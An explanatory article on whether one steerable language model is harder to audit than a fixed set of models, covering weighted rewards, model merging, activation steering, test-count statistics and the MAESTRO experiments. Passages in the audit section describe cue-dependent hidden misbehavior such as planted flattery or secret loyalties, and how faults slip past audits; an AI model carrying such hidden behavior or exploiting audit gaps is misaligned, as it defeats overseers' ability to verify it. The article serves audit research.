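# Is one steerable AI model harder to audit than a set of fixed ones?

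## The two arrangements and what an audit looks for

A steerable AI model changes its behavior when someone gives it a control setting at the time of use, without retraining. The alternative is a fixed set of models, each trained separately for one preference and offered without a control setting. Developers build both because people want different things from an AI system, and some of those things conflict. An auditor checking whether the product ever misbehaves has a different job in each case, and it isn't obvious which is harder.

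Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train language models on harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, three objectives chosen because they conflict. If a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest, a very harmless assistant advises calling a professional, a very helpful one gives full instructions, and a very funny one jokes about tenants who won't leave. A developer could sell such an assistant as five fixed models: one specialist for each objective, one that weights all three equally, and one that weights harmlessness at 50%, helpfulness at 30% and humor at 20%. Or the developer could sell one model and let the customer choose any weighting.

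The names of the objectives can be misleading. In training, a reward model (a separate network that reads a question and an answer and returns a number) scores each objective, so "humor" means whatever that network scores highly. The humor scorer that Lee and colleagues use is a classifier for humorous text, and in effect it rewards brief, casual replies over long expository ones. A customer who turns up the humor may mostly get shorter answers.

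### Weights, scores and the Pareto front

Preference weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. The set of all possible weights, called the weight simplex, is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle puts all the weight on one objective. The five fixed models correspond to five points in this triangle, while the steerable model accepts any point in it.

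The weighted-sum reward is w·r, where w is the set of weights and r is the three scores of a behavior. Each score is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this operation by its usual name, linear scalarization. In the invented example below, the assistant has only six possible behaviors, with average scores between 0 and 1. The last two columns give w·r for two choices of weights, listed in the order harmless, helpful, humor.

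| Behavior | Harmless | Helpful | Humor | w·r at 50/30/20 | w·r at 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.58** | 0.52 |
| Thorough | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Playful | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Balanced | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | **0.56** |
| Light | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Muddled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

At 50/30/20 the cautious behavior scores highest, at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58. Moving ten points of weight from harmlessness to helpfulness puts the balanced behavior first instead, and the harmlessness score the customer gets falls from 0.90 to 0.60. A real model has far more than six possible behaviors, so the change may well be gradual, but the definition of the weighted sum doesn't guarantee that.

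One behavior Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Balanced dominates muddled, so no customer who cares only about these three scores should want muddled. The other five behaviors form the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

But a behavior can be on the front without being the best under any choice of weights, and light is an example. The average of the scores for balanced and playful is 0.55, 0.40 and 0.60, which matches light on harmlessness and beats it on the other two. So under any weights, either balanced or playful scores higher than light. Lee and colleagues call the part of the front that weighted sums can reach "supported". A collection that holds a best behavior for every choice of weights is called a convex coverage set, and here it consists of cautious,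 thorough, playful and balanced. That collection may not be enough if customers' wishes can't be written as a weighted sum. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) therefore uses the whole Pareto front for the general case, where all one knows is that customers prefer higher scores.

For an auditor, the main limitation is that the front describes only the objectives that somebody scored. A behavior on the front can still include flattering users or inventing citations, because no column in the table measures either.

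### How developers build each arrangement

The most direct way to produce the fixed set is to do one training run per preference. The developer picks the weights and has the model generate answers. The reward models score those answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters toward a higher w·r. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Then the developer picks the next weights and starts over. Five preferences require five runs and produce five sets of parameters to store.

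The steerable alternative is to train one model across many weights. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same split in reinforcement learning generally, between methods that keep a separate policy for each weight vector and methods that learn one policy with the weights as an input. The simplest way to give a language model the weights is to write them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question, followed by a short description of each objective. At each training step they draw new weights, write them into the prompt, and score the answer with the same weights, so that the model learns to connect the stated numbers with the trade-off. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *One Model for All*, using numbered tags instead of a sentence.

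The customer's weights can also enter through the model's parameters. *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate copy of part of the network for each objective. That part can be the whole network, only the attention layers, or only the last layer. When a customer names the weights, the system averages the copies in those proportions and runs the result as an ordinary model. The copies train together on weights drawn from across the simplex, so the training covers the averaged models too. *Panacea* (2024) instead inserts the weights as numbers in small matrices added to the model's layers. All these designs look the same from the outside, since the customer supplies three numbers and gets an answer. An auditor who can see inside will find the same parameters at every setting in the prompt-based design, and different effective parameters at each setting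 in the other two.

Merging, which means averaging the parameters of several models to obtain a new one, makes the two arrangements less distinct. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start from one pre-trained model and train one specialist per objective. If θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the specialists' parameters, the model for weights w has parameters w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃. Three of the five fixed assistants would be enough to fill the whole triangle this way, without further training.

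Why should averaged parameters work at all? A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no general reason to expect half of one network plus half of another to do anything sensible. Rame and colleagues rest their method on a working hypothesis called linear mode connectivity. In their version, the merged model scores at least as high on each objective as the weighted average of the specialists' own scores:

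R_k(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃) ≥ w₁R_k(θ₁) + w₂R_k(θ₂) + w₃R_k(θ₃), for every objective k.

Here R_k(θ) is the average score on objective k of the model with parameters θ. If the harmlessness specialist scores 0.9 on harmlessness and the humor specialist scores 0.5 on it, merging them equally should give a model that scores at least 0.7. The hypothesis depends on the specialists having stayed close to a shared starting point, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. It also covers only the scored objectives. No training run optimized the merged model itself, which is the main difference from the jointly trained copies of Wang and colleagues.

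Activation steering adds a way to control a language model after training. As the model processes text, each layer passes on long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's at a chosen layer. Adding the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated prompt pushes the output toward the first of the pair. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) gives the general formula, h′ = h + λd, where h is the original activation, d the direction and λ the strength. A common way to get d is to average the activations over many examples that show the behavior and subtract the average over examples that don't.

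Unlike preference weights, which are bounded because they must sum to one, the steering strength λ can take any value, including negative ones that push the opposite way. The model also never trained with the steering vector added, at any strength. Anyone with access to the activations can add this control to any of the five fixed assistants, possibly long after an auditor has approved that assistant.

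### What an audit is, and three ways to hide something from it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a qualified party systematically examining an organization's records, technology and claims to give others assurance about them. Part of the work is verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that the assistant rejects any harmlessness weight below 20%. Another part is evaluation, which measures properties of the system, such as how the assistant actually answers at 20%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "alignment auditing" to mean investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. The choice between a steerable model and a fixed set matters most for alignment auditing, because the auditor has limited time and doesn't know in advance what to look for.

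Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include their assumptions and to expire when those assumptions stop holding. A finding about the fixed set might apply to five particular parameter files. A finding about the steerable model would also have to specify a range of settings and how a setting enters the model. If a customer merges two of the five files or adds a steering vector to one of them, the finding doesn't cover the resulting model.

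"Which arrangement hides more?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ.

The question can be about bad settings that nobody tested. A steerable assistant might behave well at each corner of the triangle and in the middle, but answer questions about overdoses with jokes at 45% harmless, 15% helpful and 40% humor. An interpolation failure occurs when a model behaves worse at a setting between tested ones than its behavior at the tested ones would suggest. The fixed set has no in-between settings unless someone merges its members, and an auditor can test all five models. However, they come from five separate training runs, any of which could go wrong, and a clean result on the humor specialist is weak evidence about the helpfulness specialist.

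An auditor can also check whether a control does what its label says. Controllability is the degree to which changing the control setting changes behavior in the intended direction. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, from side effects, which are changes nobody requested. The paper works with text attributes such as length and formality, but the same geometry applies to traits such as humor and harmlessness. Suppose a customer requests a 0.4 increase in humor and no other change, but humor rises by 0.3 and harmlessness falls by 0.2. The miscalibration is the missing 0.1 divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.25. The side effect is the unrequested 0.2 divided by the total distance moved, √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36, or about 0.55. An auditor who measured only humor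 would find that the control delivered three-quarters of the requested change and would miss the loss of harmlessness. For activation steering, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) examines side effects on language quality, general task ability, and safety and reliability.

The meaning of a label also depends on the design. In the design by Lee and colleagues, "50% harmless" is the weight given to harmlessness in a sum, and the resulting harmlessness score could be nearly anything. The design by He and colleagues adds a penalty during training when the scores stray too far from the stated weights, so the percentage is closer to a target for the score. An auditor has to know which meaning applies before testing whether the model matches its label. A fixed model can also have a wrong label, but there is only one label to check per model, and no claim about what happens when the setting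 changes.

The remaining sense concerns misbehavior that depends on something other than the control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call misaligned behavior conditional if it appears only when the context contains certain cues, and unconditional if no such cue is necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues built their test models with a similar contrast in mind. Some of the behaviors they planted, such as flattery, can appear in a great many responses, while others, such as a secret loyalty to some country, may surface only when the conversation reaches the right topic. Either arrangement can have a fault that depends on a cue, and testing more control settings does little to reveal it if none of the test questions contains that cue.

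The three senses can also overlap. A fault might appear only when a cue and a setting occur together, such as a question about boats and a humor weight above 60%. If the weights enter through the prompt, the control setting is also text in the context, so it could act as a cue.

The models in the fixed set can also be steered to some extent, because every language model responds to its prompt. A company that deploys one usually writes a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which can ask for a persona, a tone or a set of priorities. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats this as a form of steerability and measures how far sarcastic or cold personas move commercial models from their defaults. Models may not fully comply with such instructions. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes this resistance to training that pulls models back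 toward one generic, accommodating assistant. A customer can still tell the humor specialist to answer like a safety inspector, or the harmlessness specialist to be less cautious.

A set of fixed models removes the declared control but leaves the undeclared one, the instructions customers type. An auditor of the steerable model has to check both. The declared control is the easier one to audit because it has a known range that the auditor can step through point by point, while nobody can list every instruction a customer might type.

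## What theory says about untested settings

If a switch accepts the labels 1 to 5 and passes each conversation to the fixed assistant with that number, the five assistants behind it look from outside like one steerable model with five control settings. Conversely, if a developer locks a steerable model to five settings, no outside test can distinguish it from five fixed models. In general, K fixed models behave exactly like one model that accepts only the labels 1 to K.

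So steerability alone can't make a product harder to test from outside. Any behavioral difference has to come from something the switch lacks. A steerable model usually accepts many more than five settings. Its settings also share parameters, so a fault that training creates at one setting can appear at others. And a customer may change the setting mid-conversation, which makes the model continue text it wrote under different weights. Even five settings allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences over ten messages. A fixed set has this last problem only if the platform lets customers switch assistants and keep the transcript.

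Most of the available theory concerns the extra settings.

### Choosing at random among audited models

A developer can offer every point in the triangle without building a new model. When a customer asks for 50% harmless, 30% helpful and 20% humor, the system picks one of the three specialists at random with those probabilities, and that specialist handles the whole conversation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* calls this a mixture policy. Its average scores are the weighted averages of its members' scores, and the same holds for anything else one can average over conversations, including harm that nobody scored. If model k causes harm in a share h_k of conversations and the system picks it with probability w_k, the harm rate is

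h(w) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_K h_K, which is never above the largest h_k.

Suppose the harmlessness, helpfulness and humor specialists have harm rates of 0.01%, 0.09% and 0.05%. If they are weighted 50/30/20, the mixture's harm rate is 0.042%. No choice of weights can raise it above 0.09%, so auditing the three specialists covers every mixture of them.

That average assumes the customer accepts whichever model comes up. A customer who can start new conversations can redraw until the helpfulness specialist appears, which takes 3.3 tries on average at a 30% probability. From then on, the harm rate is 0.09%, whatever the weights. The rate can be somewhat higher, because the worst model may depend on the question. If the three specialists fail on entirely different questions, someone who tries every question on all three could get harm on up to 0.15% of them. Anyone with open access to the fixed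 set can do the same, so against a determined customer the random draw is no riskier than open access, and no safer.

Mixtures can also perform worse than a single behavior. In the earlier table of six behaviors, drawing equally from cautious and thorough gives average scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.15, while balanced reaches 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40. The *Survey* points out that only mixtures of neighboring behaviors on the front stay optimal, and that a coin flip may be an inappropriate way to choose a patient's treatment. Someone who asks for an assistant that is half cautious probably wants a moderately careful answer every time, rather than a refusal in half of their conversations.

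Prompt conditioning and merging are meant to produce the moderately careful answer, but they lose the guarantee. A prompt-conditioned model processes "Be 45% harmless, 15% helpful, 40% humor" like any other input. Training on similar prompts makes similar behavior likely, but no equation relates the harm rate at this prompt to the rate at any other.

Merging has an equation for the model's parameters but not for its behavior. In a tiny network where the strength of some harmful behavior is a × b, one specialist could have a = 2 and b = 0, and another a = 0 and b = 2. Neither shows the behavior, but averaging their parameters gives a = 1 and b = 1, so the merged model shows it with strength 1. The linearity hypothesis behind rewarded soups would rule this out only if one of the objectives measured that behavior. Lee and colleagues also describe multi-objective decoding, which blends several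 models' predictions for each next word. This resembles a random draw among the models, but the guarantee requires one draw per conversation, and blending word by word can produce an answer that no member would have written alone.

### What the best possible reward allows between tested weights

Theory has more to offer on the weighted reward itself. Let V*(w) be the highest weighted-sum reward that any behavior achieves at weights w. For one fixed behavior, the weighted sum w·r is linear in the weights, so with two objectives its graph is a straight line. V* is the upper edge of all these lines, and such an edge can only bend upward. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that V* is convex, continuous and piecewise linear in finite decision problems. Convexity means that for any two settings u and v, and any λ between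 0 and 1,

V*(λu + (1−λ)v) ≤ λV*(u) + (1−λ)V*(v).

This holds because the best behavior at the in-between setting earns a reward there equal to the same average of its rewards at u and v, and its reward at each of those settings can't exceed the highest reward possible at that setting.

An auditor who knows the best behaviors at u and v therefore has a ceiling on the best reward at any setting between them. The auditor also has a floor, because both behaviors remain possible there. The table gives a new invented example with three possible behaviors. Weights are again in the order harmless, helpful, humor, and bold marks the best behavior at each setting.

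| Behavior | Harmless | Helpful | Humor | w·r at 60/20/20 | w·r at 40/40/20 | w·r at 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 | **0.60** | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.56 | **0.64** |
| Comic | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 | **0.58** | 0.61 |

Suppose the auditor tests only the two outer settings and finds stern and expert. At the setting halfway between, the ceiling on the best reward is (0.60 + 0.64)/2 = 0.62, and the floor is 0.56, which expert would earn there. The two tests therefore narrow the best reward at this untested setting to a range of 0.06. The true best is 0.58.

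But the harmlessness score is 0.90 at one tested setting, 0.50 at the other, and 0.40 at a setting between them. This is an interpolation failure on a scored objective, even though the model is optimal at all three settings. Compared with expert, comic scores somewhat lower on harmlessness, much lower on helpfulness, and much higher on humor. That trade-off improves the weighted total only while the helpfulness weight is moderate.

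With two objectives this can't happen to an optimal model. Let r(u) and r(v) be the scores of the best behaviors at u and v. Each is at least as good as the other at its own setting, so u·r(u) ≥ u·r(v) and v·r(v) ≥ v·r(u). Adding the two inequalities gives

(v − u)·(r(v) − r(u)) ≥ 0.

If the move from u to v only shifts weight from helpfulness to harmlessness, the change in the harmlessness score must be at least as large as the change in the helpfulness score, counting a fall as negative. If harmlessness fell, helpfulness would have to fall too, and the old behavior would be better on both. So the harmlessness score at an in-between setting lies between the scores at the two tested settings. This argument fails with a third objective, such as humor, because a gain there can offset losses in both of the others.

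Even with two objectives, the scores can jump between tested weights. Park and colleagues use an example with one situation and three actions, whose rewards on the two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The second action is best at weights 49/51, and the first is best at 51/49. The best weighted reward is 1.53 at both settings and hardly changes between them, but the first objective's reward jumps from 0 to 3.

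Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version and applies it to language models. A small change in the reward changes the optimal value by a proportionally small amount. But when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch which one is best. If a model chooses evenly among m tied actions, such a change can move (m − 1)/m of the probability, or half for a two-way tie. Near-ties should be common in language, because many replies to the same question deserve about the same score. One of two tied replies may contain an invented citation that no objective penalizes. Xu's theorem allows any small change in the reward, but changing the preference weights produces only some of those changes. An auditor can't use the theorem to work out how many jumps a particular triangle contains.

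Some training methods smooth out the jumps, at least in theory. Xu proves that entropy regularization, which rewards a model for keeping its choices random, makes behavior change continuously with the reward, though the model sometimes chooses a worse action as a result. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect. In Lee and colleagues' ideal solution, an answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(w·r/β) and then rescaled, where β is the strength of the penalty. For the three actions above, with equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, moving the weights from 49/51 to 51/49 raises the first action's probability from about 35% to 64%. With β = 0.01, the same move raises it from 0.2% to 99.8%. That change is still continuous, but it would look like a jump to an auditor who tests every ten points of weight.

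Another option is to stop adding up the objectives. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which mainly penalizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. They prove that each preference has exactly one optimal set of scores, and that these scores change at a limited rate as the preference changes, provided every weight stays above some minimum. The proof concerns only the scores and covers only problems with finite lists of states and actions, and they offer no such analysis for neural networks.

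### When one model can match every specialist

The results above about V* describe the best possible behavior at each setting, and a trained model may fall short of it. The ceiling still applies, since no model can exceed the best possible behavior. The floor, which matters more to an auditor, is not guaranteed for a trained model. It assumed that the behavior from a tested setting would still be available nearby, but a model that answers well at 60/20/20 may fail to do the same at 50/30/20.

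Common performance measures can hide this kind of failure. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, discuss one such measure, expected utility. To calculate it, evaluators find the model's best result for each possible preference, whatever setting produced it, and average these results. This assumes that each setting produces the behavior it is meant to, which conditioning doesn't guarantee. If a bug swapped the labels "80% harmless" and "80% humor", the expected utility would not change. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that a model can do well on the standard measures while ignoring its preference input.

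What would have to be true for one model to replace all the separately trained ones? Lee and colleagues state the condition, which they call realizability. Write J_w(θ) for the weighted reward that a conditioned model with parameters θ earns at weights w. Here V*(w) is the best that any parameters could earn if they had to serve only those weights. The condition is that some single θ* satisfies

J_w(θ*) > V*(w) − ε for every w in the simplex.

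If this holds for every ε, one model can match the optimum for every preference as closely as desired. For K labels, a network large enough to contain K specialists and a switch easily meets the condition. A whole triangle has infinitely many settings but may not need infinitely many behaviors. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) explains that linear preferences require only the behaviors in a convex coverage set, which can be finite. A network that contained all of these behaviors and chose correctly among them would serve the whole triangle, and auditing each behavior would cover the triangle too. The set could still be enormous for a language model, because there are so many possible prompts and so many possible responses to each.

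The condition is also hard to confirm. An auditor can compare the conditioned model with separately trained models at several weights, but the largest gap found is only a lower bound on ε, because an untested weight may have a larger one. Even if θ* exists, training may not find it. The condition also applies only to the weighted sum. In the table above, a model that uses expert at 40/40/20 loses 0.02 of weighted reward compared with comic, but its harmlessness score is 0.50 instead of 0.40, so two models within 0.03 of the optimum can differ by 0.10 in harmlessness.

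### Counting the tests

None of these results limits harm at an untested setting of a real model, so the alternative is to test many settings. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, an auditor needs 2,995 independent tests without a failure. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. More generally, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of 1 − δ^(1/n) on the failure rate, where δ is the accepted chance of error. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this formula to robot control and finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 3/n, so *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that a limit of one failure in a billion would take about three billion runs.

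A failure rate has to be reported with the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published evaluations and warns that a 0% reported without a denominator may be rounded, so it doesn't even establish that there were no failures.

The chance of wrongly clearing at least one setting grows with the number of settings tested. Suppose all 66 settings of a model have a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, and the auditor runs 2,995 tests on each. About three settings will pass by luck, and the developer could then sell those three as certified. To be 95% confident that every cleared setting is below the 0.1% limit, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance among the settings. This works because the chance that at least one clearance is wrong is no larger than the sum of the individual chances (the union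 bound). With five fixed models, each gets an error allowance of 1%, which requires about 4,600 tests per model and 23,000 in all.

The auditor might test the steerable model on a grid that moves each weight in steps of 0.1. With M objectives, the grid has (M + 9)! / (10! × (M − 1)!) settings, one for each way to divide ten steps among the objectives. Three objectives give 66 settings, each with an error allowance of 0.05/66.

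| What the auditor tests | Settings | Tests per setting | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed models | 5 | 4,600 | 23,000 |
| Grid, two objectives | 11 | 5,400 | 59,000 |
| Grid, three objectives | 66 | 7,200 | 474,000 |
| Grid, four objectives | 286 | 8,600 | 2.5 million |
| Grid, six objectives | 3,003 | 11,000 | 33 million |

Most of the increase comes from the number of settings, which grows thirteenfold, from five to 66. The stricter error allowance raises the tests per setting by only a bit more than half. If one failure anywhere rejects the whole product, the auditor doesn't need to divide the error allowance among the settings. A product with one bad setting then passes only if that setting passes, so 2,995 tests per setting are enough. The fixed set needs about 15,000 tests in total and the three-objective grid about 198,000, which is still thirteen times as many.

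The comparison is a little unfair to steerable models, because the number of tests depends on how many behaviors the developer offers. Sixty-six fixed models would need as many tests as 66 grid settings, plus 66 training runs, and a steerable model locked to five settings would need only 23,000 tests.

These numbers also apply only to random questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a skilled search for failures can be far more efficient. If an attack would work 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean random prompts would in distinguishing a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% one. A skilled search over control settings could be more efficient in the same way, but the two success rates are difficult to know. If the attack works equally often on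 acceptable and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence under Kaur's formula.

### Between the grid points

An auditor who finds no problems at the grid settings can't conclude anything about 45/15/40, which isn't on the grid, without assuming that the failure rate doesn't change too quickly as the weights change. The standard form of this assumption is a Lipschitz condition: there is a number L such that moving a share t of the weight from some objectives to others changes the failure rate by at most L × t.

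Every setting in the triangle is within 6.7 points of weight of a setting on the three-objective grid. If the failure rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per ten points of weight moved, and every grid setting is below 0.1%, then every setting in the triangle is below 0.167%. To show that the whole triangle is below 0.1%, the auditor would have to show that every grid setting is below 0.033%, which takes about 21,600 tests at each and 1.4 million in all.

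The arithmetic is easy given L, but nobody knows L in advance, and estimating it takes experiments at in-between settings. A similar bound for an ideal model follows from the penalty formula of Lee and colleagues. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, moving a share t of the weight multiplies the probability of any answer by at most e^(2t/β). With β = 0.1, the failure rate between grid settings is then at most 3.8 times the rate at the nearest grid setting. Unusually, this bound also covers failures that no objective scores. But with β = 0.01 the factor is over 600,000, which is too loose to be useful. The derivation also assumes that the starting model doesn't depend on the weights, but Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, so their starting model already responds to them.

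A developer can avoid the problem by rounding each request to the nearest audited setting. The product is then a fixed set of 66 models, by the label equivalence. A customer who asks for 45/15/40 gets 40/20/40 or another nearby setting.

### Average and worst case

An auditor can run far fewer tests by drawing a random point from the simplex for each question and running the model at that setting. If about 3,000 of these tests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the average failure rate over all settings is below 0.1%. The number of tests needed does not depend on the number of objectives.

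The limit applies only to the average failure rate across settings, so a model can meet it and still fail often in a few of them. Suppose the model fails in one conversation out of ten in 0.5% of the settings and never fails anywhere else. Its average failure rate is 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.05%, which is within the limit. About 15 of the 3,000 tests would use the settings where it fails, and there is a 22% chance that none of them would produce a failure. A customer who prefers those settings would see failures in 10% of conversations, a hundred times the limit.

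The grid might also miss the region. Its 66 settings are the corners of 100 small cells, each with 1% of the triangle's area. A region with 0.5% of the area can fit inside one cell without touching a corner.

With more objectives, even 0.5% of the settings can include popular ones. If the auditor draws points uniformly from the six-objective simplex, the chance that humor gets more than 65% of the weight is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. So only about 16 of 3,000 random tests would have the assistant mainly trying to be funny, although many customers might want that. Sampling from the settings customers use would make the average more relevant, but it would still be an average, and it would become outdated when customers' habits changed.

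Proofs can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if a proof covers all but a thousandth of a program's inputs, the number of runs required falls from three billion to three million. Applied to control settings, the method would still allow a high failure rate in the unproved part if that part is small enough.

Training has the same weakness, and it may produce the kind of region that a random audit tends to miss. Lee and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first earns Δ more reward than the second on most preference weights and Δ less on a share q of them. Its average reward is higher by (1 − 2q)Δ, so training that maximizes the average would select it. If q = 0.5%, this choice raises the average by 0.99Δ, but the worst-served customers lose Δ. Their remedy is to keep shifting training toward the preferences that the current model serves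 worst, as measured by the reward. A setting that scores well but causes harm the reward doesn't measure would get no extra training.

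## Experiments comparing one conditioned model with separately trained ones

Lee and colleagues built this remedy into a training method called MAESTRO, which they used to train a single model that reads the weights of two objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, in its prompt. They tested this model at eleven weightings, from 0/100 to 100/0 in steps of ten points, and compared it with eleven models, each trained for one of those weightings. All the models started from Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and learned from the same reward models.

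The single model reportedly matched or outperformed the eleven separately trained models. Training it took 8.95 hours on an A100 graphics processor, while training the eleven took 101.94 hours, or about 9.3 hours each. Each behavior added by separate training therefore takes roughly as long as training the whole steerable model, which gives developers a good reason to offer only a few. Adding a setting to a steerable model takes the developer no extra training, but an auditor still has to do as much work to check it as they would for a separately trained model.

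### How MAESTRO chooses its training weights

MAESTRO draws its training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one adjustable number per objective. If all the numbers are 1, every weighting is equally likely. Larger numbers favor the center of the simplex, and numbers below 1 favor its edges and corners.

Training starts with every number at 1. At each step, the model answers eight questions under weights drawn from the current distribution. An update rule, called the adversary, adjusts the numbers so that low-scoring weightings become more likely. The model then answers 64 questions under weights from the adjusted distribution and learns from the scores. The adversary uses each answer's approximate rank within its batch of eight rather than its raw score, because an objective with larger scores would otherwise dominate.

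The adversary chooses a distribution over weightings instead of the single worst one. If it chose only the worst, training would improve only that point, and the target would jump whenever another point became the worst. A distribution spreads training over nearby weightings. However, a two-objective Dirichlet distribution can only have one peak or lean toward the ends, so if a model does badly in two narrow regions away from the ends, the adversary can't concentrate on both at once.

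Low reward is also an imperfect sign of poor training. Lee and colleagues find much lower weighted scores near the center than at the corners, so the adversary moves toward the center. Part of that dip is unavoidable because V* is convex, which means even a perfect model can't earn more at an in-between setting than the weighted average of what it earns at the corners.

Lee and colleagues tried three distributions fixed in advance, and which one worked depended on the objectives. Setting both parameters to 5 clusters the training weights around the center. This was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed, meaning that the model's scores changed little across the weightings. An edge-heavy distribution, with both parameters at 0.5, recovered much of the range of scores, although MAESTRO did better.

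When both of the distribution's numbers are 5, fewer than one training question in 500 gives either objective more than 90% of the weight, compared with about 41% when both are 0.5. With 5s, training therefore included very few examples of the weighting a customer would choose for a mostly funny assistant. But the same recipe worked for the other pair of objectives, so an auditor can't tell from the recipe alone whether changing the weights will change the model's behavior.

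### What the scores show

Lee and colleagues report hypervolume, the most common score in this field. With two objectives, each behavior defines a rectangle from a poor reference point to the behavior's two scores, and hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover together. In the six-behavior table at the start, cautious scores 0.9 and 0.3 on harmlessness and helpfulness, balanced scores 0.6 and 0.6, and thorough scores 0.3 and 0.9. With the reference point at zero, the three rectangles together cover 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.54. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

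They also report the weighted score at the setting where each method performs worst. The table gives both measures, averaged over five training runs, for questions from BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful requests.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Worst setting | Hypervolume, humor–helpful | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |
| Bone Soups (merged models) | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
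| Rewarded soups (merged models) | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Panacea (one model) | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewards-in-Context (one model) | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |

These numbers don't include the eleven separately trained models. Lee and colleagues only plot those models' scores, so the claim that the conditioned model matches them rests on comparing curves. For three objectives, they evaluated 13 weightings, about a fifth of the 66 possible in steps of 10 percentage points. They describe the result relative to merged models and Rewards-in-Context, not separately trained models.

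One summarization task had two objectives, the quality of the summary and its faithfulness to the original post. With one choice of quality scorer, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at all eleven settings. Separately trained models also differed only slightly, because the two scorers barely conflicted. A customer could move the slider in either product and get nearly the same summary.

The model's behavior also depends on the text that accompanies the objective weights in the prompt. Removing the short descriptions of the objectives narrowed the range of behavior at the extremes. Auditors would have to include the exact prompt text with any finding, since a developer could edit it without changing the model's parameters.

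### Earlier and later comparisons

Wang and colleagues made an earlier comparison in 2024 with much smaller models, mostly of 220 million parameters. The models summarized news articles under three rewards: similarity to a reference summary, factual consistency and overall quality. When all the weight went to one reward, separately trained models beat the conditioned one. The conditioned model did better at the weightings in between, but only against merged models. No separate models had been trained for those weightings.

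They also give a small example of how intermediate weights can lead to an output that neither specialist gives. Suppose a model can produce three outputs, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two objectives. A specialist in either objective always gives the output that scores 1 on it. A model trained for equal weights will learn to give the third output, because it has the highest average score. An auditor who had read every answer from both specialists would never have seen that output.

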